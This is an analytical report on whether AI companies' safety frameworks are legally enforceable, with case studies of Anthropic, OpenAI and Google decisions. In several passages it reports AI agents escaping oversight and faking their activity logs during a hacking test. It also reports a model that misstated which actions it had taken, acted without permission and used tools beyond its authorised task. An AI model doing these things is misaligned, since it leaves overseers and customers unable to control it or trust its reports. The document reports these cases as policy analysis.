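The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors.

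SB 53 lets each company decide how much danger is too much and which safeguards to use, so a framework that promised very little could apparently comply. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a rule and release a model before explaining the change.

To win a case, the attorney general would have to prove that the company and its model were large enough for SB 53 to apply, that the framework required a certain step, and that the company didn't take it. The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A company has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

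The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter sales pace, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. In the invented example where a company gained $1.6 billion by skipping a delay, the state would have to prove 1,600 violations to cancel the gain. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so an unsafe release might be one violation or one for every day the model stayed on sale. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

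A fine that small won't deter a developer by itself. But a court's finding that the developer broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and staff, and help other lawsuits against it.

### Models below the threshold

SB 53 may not cover much of what Anthropic sells. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. SB 53 counts that stage too, so the models aren't below the threshold merely because Anthropic counted less than the law does.

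A company needs only one model above SB 53's threshold to fall under the law, and since Anthropic said "most", it presumably has at least one. But the law requires the framework to cover only models above the threshold, and requires safety reports on release only for those models. Anthropic could therefore release a smaller model without a report, even if it were the most capable on the market. If a company's framework also promises safeguards for smaller models, it is unclear whether breaking that promise would violate SB 53. The ban on misleading statements about the framework might still apply, and the whistleblower rules cover general-purpose models of any size.

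Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the rules did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face because they relied on this training-compute threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs. The company expects the change to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

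A state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He may have meant the definition of a reportable incident rather than the computing threshold. Most reportable incidents involve deaths, injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack arguably fits that description, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test of their hacking ability. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

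Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack. One expert suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. California's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

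The most direct accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's own Preparedness Framework. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first that OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under that framework. The framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

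OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Fortune. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a task alone for a long time. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it published with the model. It had also written in the system card that it was applying the High level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached it.

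The two sides disagreed mainly about what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's interpretation is possible, but the company wrote the ambiguous sentence and clarified it only when releasing a model it applied to. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation and has taken no known action, so nobody with legal authority has decided who was right. Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project, California would still have to prove that OpenAI had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and companies usually keep the amount of computation they use secret.

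A similar accusation followed the Hugging Face attack in July. The Midas Project's founder and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune that OpenAI's experimental model seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to put certain safeguards in place before developing such a model further. SB 53 also covers the risks of using a model inside the company, so breaching the framework before release could violate the law.

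### Employees who report a breach

Outsiders rarely see a company break its framework, so enforcement may depend on an employee reporting it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden of proof helps the employee, because employers can usually find another reason for a dismissal.

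The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who happened to find a faked test result might not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

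The programmer would have some protection under an older California law, which covers any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager with the power to deal with it. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework often broke no law. SB 53 made this illegal, at least for the largest companies and models, and so extended the older law's protection to many more people. Neither law generally protects someone who goes to a journalist. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports, which should give the first sign of how often people use the new rules.

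### New York, Europe and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 made it much more like California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and release reports. According to Davis Polk, New York will have a dedicated office within its financial regulator that can make rules and enforce some of the duties. This office may develop more expertise than an attorney general's office that handles every kind of case. The maximum fines are still small. KnowTheTech's *New York's RAISE Act* puts them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million legislators first wanted. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which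 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act.

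Signatories must write a safety framework, send it and any updates to the Commission's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must do so in advance and show the regulator how it applied them. This resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it shows that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If Anthropic's annual revenue were four times its third-quarter sales, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. That exceeds the $1.6 billion gain in the invented example, so a company certain of being caught would wait, but one with a 50% chance of being caught would release the model. The Act uses the previous year's revenue, which makes the fine smaller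 for a company that is growing fast. The Commission has had these powers over general-purpose models for only four months, so it has had little chance to show how it will use them.

In the United States, the federal government might override the state laws. Congress rejected a ban on state AI regulation in 2025, and 36 state attorneys general opposed a later attempt to add one to the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI rules. An order can direct federal agencies to challenge a state law, but it can't repeal one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review.

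The latest proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and override state laws on developing AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would probably not override a state's general law on deceptive business practices, because it is aimed at laws specifically about AI model development.

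### Misleading the public

In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's public benefit corporation over the Hugging Face attack. A year earlier, he had negotiated to keep the company in the state. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which has a computing threshold.

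Much of the case rests on the state's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

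Under the unfair competition law, the state has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone lost money. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and courts can count every deceptive message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants a court order against OpenAI. An order to maintain a particular safeguard would bind the company more tightly than its framework does, because only the court could change the order.

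The FTC can act against deception nationwide, but it has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. A first offence often leads to an order rather than a fine, but these orders typically last 20 years, and breaking one can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of an FTC probe into OpenAI and other AI developers.

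A safety promise may be harder for the FTC to enforce than a privacy promise, because a safety promise mostly protects people other than the customer. The FTC normally presumes that explicit claims matter to customers, but a developer could argue that its safety promise did not.

Laws against deception also do little to stop a company from withdrawing a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A regulator would have to show that the old promise misled people while it was in force, perhaps because the company never meant to keep it.

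### Misleading investors

Once a company sells shares to the public, false statements about safety can cost it a lot of money. If the registration statement, the legal filing that contains the prospectus, includes a materially false statement, investors who bought shares issued in the initial public offering can sue without proving that the company lied deliberately. For most other statements, they have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their losses.

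Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had falsely claimed that outsiders tested every model before release. If the truth came out and the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60, investors could claim up to $23 a share. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so total claims could reach about $22.5 billion, or 22,500 times the maximum fine under SB 53. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

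But these suits protect shareholders from false statements and do not protect the public from dangerous models. A company that accurately told investors it might release a dangerous model would face little legal risk from them.

In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims that exaggerated their use of AI. Those claims were easy to check because they were factual statements about how the firms used AI.

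Vague ideals are much harder to sue over. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated its code of conduct. Shareholders sued, arguing that his violations made the company's statements about its ethics false. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that a code of ethics expresses aspirations and that failing to meet them doesn't make the code a false statement of fact. Lawyers call such statements "puffery", meaning they are too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

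The coal company Massey Energy fared worse after an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Besides advertising its commitment to safety, it had published accident rates, which were specific enough for investors to try to disprove. Investors sued, saying the rates were false. A judge let the lawsuit proceed, and it was settled for $265 million.

Anthropic's safety policy contains some promises that are hard to check and others that are easy to check. The company says it "would strongly consider" a pause if its safeguards weren't ready. To prove that false, someone would have to show that its managers hadn't thought about it seriously. The policy also requires Anthropic to show each complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which anyone with the access records could quickly check.

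### What a business customer can demand

A business customer can bargain for promises that the law doesn't require. Suppose a bank pays an AI company for its models and wants outsiders to test each new one before bank staff use it. The company's published framework promises such tests, but the bank probably can't sue if the company skips them unless their contract also requires them, because commercial contracts usually exclude anything the parties said elsewhere. A clause obliging the company to follow its framework "as amended" wouldn't help much, since the company could amend the framework to remove the tests.

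The bank would do better to list the tests in the contract and require 60 days' notice of any change. It could also ask to see the results, to stay on the old model if a new one has weaker safeguards, and to leave early with a refund.

The right to cancel a contract may do more to enforce a promise than the right to sue. To win damages, the bank has to prove that the broken promise cost it money, and AI companies' standard terms often cap damages at about a year's fees. If the company dropped its safeguards against biological weapons, the bank would have no loss that a court could measure. But if 100 customers of this size could cancel when the company dropped a safeguard, it would risk losing $1.2 billion a year in revenue, far more than California could fine it for one violation.

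Only customers with enough bargaining power can get such terms. Smaller businesses generally accept the standard contract, which often lets the provider change its service. Large customers are also likely to bargain hardest for safeguards that protect themselves, such as confidentiality. People who have no contract with the company usually can't enforce any of these safeguards.

### The incentive to promise less

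A company can reduce its legal risk by making its promises vaguer. Suppose a developer intends to use outside testers before every release but expects to miss one release in ten. It will break a promise of outside testing "before every release" about once in ten releases, but the same behaviour will hardly ever break a promise to "seek outside testing where practicable". Its lawyers will prefer the looser wording. Nobody can then hold the company to testing even nine releases in ten, so it may test fewer.

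Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the idea that companies promise less when the law can hold them to it, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI and Google had added their competitor clauses before SB 53 passed. Fear of lawsuits may also help explain why Mowshowitz found such modest safety commitments in Anthropic's prospectus, where a broken promise could cost the company the most. Neither example proves that the law made Anthropic promise less.

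Legislators can limit this problem by deciding some of the content themselves. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, regardless of what a company promised. Under SB 53, officials still have to decide how detailed a framework should be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, discusses this choice among others. But detailed rules can go out of date quickly and are hard to change.

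A law can also require companies to report what they have already done. For the models it covers, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. This leaves much less room for vagueness than a promise to "seek" outside testing next year, because the developer has to report whether outsiders tested the model it is releasing.

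## When have companies given up revenue or speed for a principle?

Regulators and courts have rarely forced an AI company to keep a safety promise, so most evidence of companies giving up revenue or speed for a principle comes from their voluntary decisions. In the survey of AI start-ups, many executives said they had turned away business on principle, but nobody verified their claims. A few decisions by larger companies are better documented, though all of them could also have had ordinary business reasons, which are more convincing in some cases than in others.

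### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was an enthusiastic military supplier before it fell out with the US Department of Defense. Claude was the first AI model allowed to handle classified military data, according to the news site Common Dreams, and AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) puts Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the department at $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

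In January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called the surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He thought the weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, might one day be critical to national defence, but said that today's AI wasn't reliable enough to run them and that he had offered to help improve its reliability. Anthropic might therefore drop its objection to autonomous weapons once AI is more reliable, but its objection to surveillance doesn't depend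 on reliability.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If that was true, the prohibitions would have barely restricted what the department planned to do, and the two sides were fighting mostly over who sets the rules.

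But they may also have meant different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous", as Fortune (2026) pointed out. For example, an agency might buy the location and browsing records of a million Americans from data brokers and ask Claude to combine them into a profile of each person. Amodei says current law lets the government buy such records without a warrant. A contract for "any lawful use" could then permit the project, which Anthropic's terms would forbid. The department offered new wording, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

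On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Conflicting court rulings

The government had issued two designations against Anthropic under separate laws, and the company challenged both. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the other, which was issued under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

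Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company mainly argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic was still waiting for an answer on November 20.

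If the ruling stands, a government that dislikes a supplier's ethical limits may be able to exclude the supplier from its contractors' military work as well as ending its own contract. Other companies considering such limits would then have to expect to lose more business.

### What the refusal cost, and who took the work

The contract was small for Anthropic, which takes in $200 million in a little over a day at its third-quarter pace.

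The designation could do more damage. It applies to military systems, including the parts that contractors supply, but a contractor may not want to keep one set of software for the Pentagon and another for everyone else. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The true loss isn't public, but if contractors who provide a hypothetical 2% of Anthropic's revenue left, it would lose about $336 million a quarter, more than the whole Pentagon contract. Any loss was small compared with Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, though the company might otherwise have grown faster.

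Anthropic also gained something. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store within days of the refusal, and giving in might have driven away some staff. A cynic could therefore call the refusal an investment in the company's reputation.

But Anthropic couldn't have known that it would turn out so well. The government was also threatening to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the two prohibitions hadn't slowed the military's adoption of Claude, so keeping them had required little sacrifice until Hegseth objected. Anthropic could then have accepted the Pentagon's compromise wording and told the public that its principles were intact. It is hard to believe that a company interested only in profit would have taken the riskier course.

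The refusal had less effect on what the military could do. Before the deadline, the Pentagon had already signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was close to one with Google, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the deadline. Sam Altman said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but the contract also allowed use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's stand may have helped OpenAI get those limits, but if they don't hold, the Pentagon will only have changed suppliers.

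Amodei also said in his statement that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue when it cut off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. By his figure, that is more than the Pentagon contract was worth. But the decision is weaker evidence of principle, because it also suited a company that competes with Chinese developers and was asking Washington for strict controls on chip exports.

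### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months and got a more restricted product.

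No published rule clearly required Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos. Since February, its Responsible Scaling Policy had contained no general promise to hold back a model, so the company could have released Mythos widely without breaking its word. The episode is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's leaders were cautious than that a commitment constrained them.

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore at least partly real, even if Anthropic benefited from the publicity. The programme also gave access to large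 organisations that might later become bigger customers.

A shortage of computing power is another plausible explanation. Anthropic gave participants free credits and then charged them five times as much for Mythos as for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests Mythos was expensive to run. If the company couldn't have served everyone anyway, the restriction cost it much less revenue than two months of general sales would have brought in.

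Anthropic also had reason to fear blame. If it had released Mythos to everyone and criminals had used it to shut down a hospital, the company could have faced lawsuits and emergency regulation while it was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

The June release fits a concern about misuse much better than a shortage of computing power. If computing power had been the only problem, Anthropic could have waited for more chips or built a cheaper model, then sold the model without special safeguards. Instead, it kept some requests away from its strongest model, which annoys paying customers. Anthropic may have been worried about the victims or about its own liability, but the release doesn't show which, because both concerns would lead it to add the same safeguards.

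The two-month delay may also have been too short to help defenders much, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by November the security firm VulnCheck had counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic had reported 4,866 others to the software's maintainers.

### OpenAI slows down over Astra

OpenAI had a more specific rule when it slowed the development of its Astra model last summer. Its Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development, as well as before release.

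On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level. It told the US government that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and said that only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work at first. The model went on sale in September.

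OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. It does say that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If OpenAI spends $100 million running a model in its research, it spends about $20 million more monitoring it. This expense is ongoing, and OpenAI could have used the same computers to serve customers or train new models.

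The attack is the obvious alternative explanation for the two-week pause. OpenAI would have needed to improve its security afterwards even if it had never published a framework, so the Critical threshold may have played no part.

One change, though, can be traced to the threshold. OpenAI required the new monitoring for its other powerful models only when they used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the August 7 finding, it required monitoring whenever staff ran Astra with tools, for any purpose. OpenAI was still under pressure from the attack, but it treated Astra more strictly than the other models because of a level it had defined in advance. Its treatment of those models is about the best evidence outsiders can get of what it would have done with Astra without the rule.

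Anthropic initially said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too.

OpenAI has since argued that restraint should not depend on one company's willingness to fall behind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for common rules requiring every developer to prove its safeguards work before passing an agreed level of capability. Such rules would also slow OpenAI's competitors, so its support for them is weaker evidence that it will give up speed for a principle than the pause itself.

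### Was GPT-6.1 Astra also a poor product?

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

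Zeff's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was sometimes dishonest about which actions it had taken. It also continued working without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, and OpenAI chose to improve future models instead of fixing this one.

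A customer with no interest in AI safety might have hated it too. Suppose a company asks the model to correct 100 addresses in its customer records. The model corrects them, deletes some other records that look like duplicates, and reports that it changed only the addresses. The company may not discover the damage until it needs the missing records. Businesses buy these models to work unsupervised, and they can't leave a model unsupervised if it hides its mistakes.

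GPT-6.1 was less trustworthy than the model it would have replaced, which was already on sale, so OpenAI had a good commercial reason to shelve it. But GPT-6.1 was also more capable, and some customers would probably have accepted its faults to get more work out of it. OpenAI gave up those sales, at least for a while.

Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra didn't delay OpenAI for very long. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Astra canceled by OpenAI after it tried to deceive humans*). On November 17, it published the safety report on the next version, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, the cancellation left a gap of two to seven weeks. OpenAI lost some of what it had spent on training, but it presumably learned something that helped with the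 next version.

A shortage of computing power could have made the decision easier. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company already turning customers away loses less by delaying a new product. But nobody has shown that the shortage influenced this decision, and GPT-6.2 arrived only weeks later.

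The news was also well timed for OpenAI. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its models. However, OpenAI confirmed the delay only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, which makes a planned publicity stunt less likely.

It is less clear which commitment OpenAI was honouring. OpenAI evidently had an internal standard for alignment, but it hadn't published a score that GPT-6.1 failed to reach. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. Jain explained the decision to reporters, but OpenAI hasn't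 said publicly who made it, and its foundation's safety committee isn't known to have been involved.

In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements slow its releases. The case of GPT-6.1 supports that claim, but outsiders can rarely check it, because they usually don't know when OpenAI intended to release a model. They knew about the October plan only because the newspaper found out.

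### How Google Cloud turned down a lender

An older case shows how a company can give a committee the power to refuse business. In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google's cloud unit to build an AI system to help it decide whom to lend money to. Reuters reported on the case in a 2021 article that Claims Journal republished.

The request went to an ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known inside the company as Lemonaid. After weeks of discussion, its members concluded that the system would have to learn from past lending decisions and might repeat discrimination against people of colour and other groups. In October they voted unanimously against the project. They also adopted a policy of refusing all financial deals related to creditworthiness until researchers found better ways to deal with the bias.

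Google had published a general principle against unfair bias in 2018, but a salesperson couldn't tell from that alone whether a particular loan project was acceptable. The committee turned the principle into a rule that anyone could apply. It had rejected three similar proposals during the previous year, and both Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on the committee, and her counterpart in sales wanted a broader ruling. A clear prohibition also helps a sales team avoid spending months on deals that the committee will reject.

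Unlike many ethics staff at other companies, this committee reviewed the deal before engineers had built anything, and it could say no.

Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. But it gave up possible future revenue rather than an existing business, and one custom project was a small loss for a company of its size. Google also had commercial reasons to refuse. American law prohibits racial discrimination in lending, so a biased system could have led to lawsuits and bad publicity, and reducing the bias might have taken more engineering work than one client was worth. The refusal was also a postponement, since the committee told the sales team that Google still hoped to develop credit products someday.

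Other committees in the same report made decisions of different kinds:

- Google blocked 13 new emotions from a tool that classified facial expressions, and considered withdrawing the whole service, which it had released in 2015.
- Microsoft spent more than two years debating software that imitates a person's voice, then released it with restrictions, including proof that the person had consented.
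- IBM refused to customise facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Six months later it stopped offering facial recognition altogether.

Withdrawing Google's existing service would have been the clearest sacrifice, because customers could already use it. IBM's refusal is harder to interpret, since the company may already have been losing interest in the technology. Reuters relied on interviews with the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had a strong incentive to describe their committees' best decisions. Outsiders could not count the doubtful projects those committees had approved.

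### A specific rule, a decision-maker and a bearable cost

| Decision | Specific written rule beforehand? | Who decided? | What the company gave up | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Yes, two prohibitions in its contracts | Amodei announced it | A $200 million contract and an unknown amount of other business | Reputation with customers and staff |
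| Anthropic restricts Mythos | No clear rule | No person named | Up to two months of general sales | Scarce computing power and fear of liability |
| OpenAI slows Astra | Yes, the "Critical" threshold | No person named | Weeks of training, and computing power for monitoring | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 | No published threshold | No person named | Two to seven weeks of sales of a better model | The model was unreliable |
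| Google Cloud refuses a lender | Only a general principle on bias | A committee of about 20 | One project and a foothold in a new market | Legal risk and the cost of reducing bias |

The link between a written rule and a company's behaviour is clearest in the Pentagon and Astra cases. To get what he wanted, Hegseth had to ask Anthropic to change its contract, which forced the company to decide openly. OpenAI's threshold led it to monitor one model more strictly than others. The link is harder to see with Mythos and GPT-6.1, because the companies could have gone ahead without clearly breaking a published promise.

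Anthropic's commitment wasn't binding in the sense used here, even though it was written into a contract. The Pentagon couldn't remove the prohibitions without Anthropic's consent, but it was eager for Anthropic to consent. The prohibitions lasted because Anthropic's leaders wanted to keep them, since a contract alone doesn't stop a company from dropping a safeguard that the other party wants gone.

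Google's arrangement depended less on one person's courage. The committee existed before the client called, its members knew that the decision was theirs, and the resulting policy gave the sales team a rule to follow next time. But its members were still employees, and senior executives could presumably have changed its powers.

Each of these companies gave up something it could do without. Anthropic lost a contract worth about a day of its later sales, OpenAI soon had another Astra model to offer, and Google didn't need a loan-scoring business. These decisions are therefore little evidence of what a company would do if keeping to a principle put a third of its revenue or its place among the leading developers at risk. Anthropic's refusal comes closest to that situation, because the government was threatening penalties whose size nobody could predict, and the company had been offered an easy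 way to avoid them.

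## When has commercial pressure overridden a principle?

AI companies have also abandoned principles that limited their sales or slowed them down. Anthropic may have done this in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Companies seldom admit that money was the reason, so outsiders have to compare a company's explanation with when it dropped the principle and what it sold afterward.

Google, OpenAI and xAI each deleted a promise. OpenAI apparently did not give another the resources it needed. Google was late with a safety report, and OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than a rule about how ChatGPT should behave.

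### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against it that April and dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract. AP reported that the company published a set of AI principles days after confirming this decision.

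Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. It promised not to build weapons or anything else meant mainly to injure people or help others injure them, and not to build surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms". The promise was narrower than it sounded. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment and search and rescue. It could even have argued that the rule allowed Maven, because software that picks out objects in drone footage isn't meant mainly to injure anyone.

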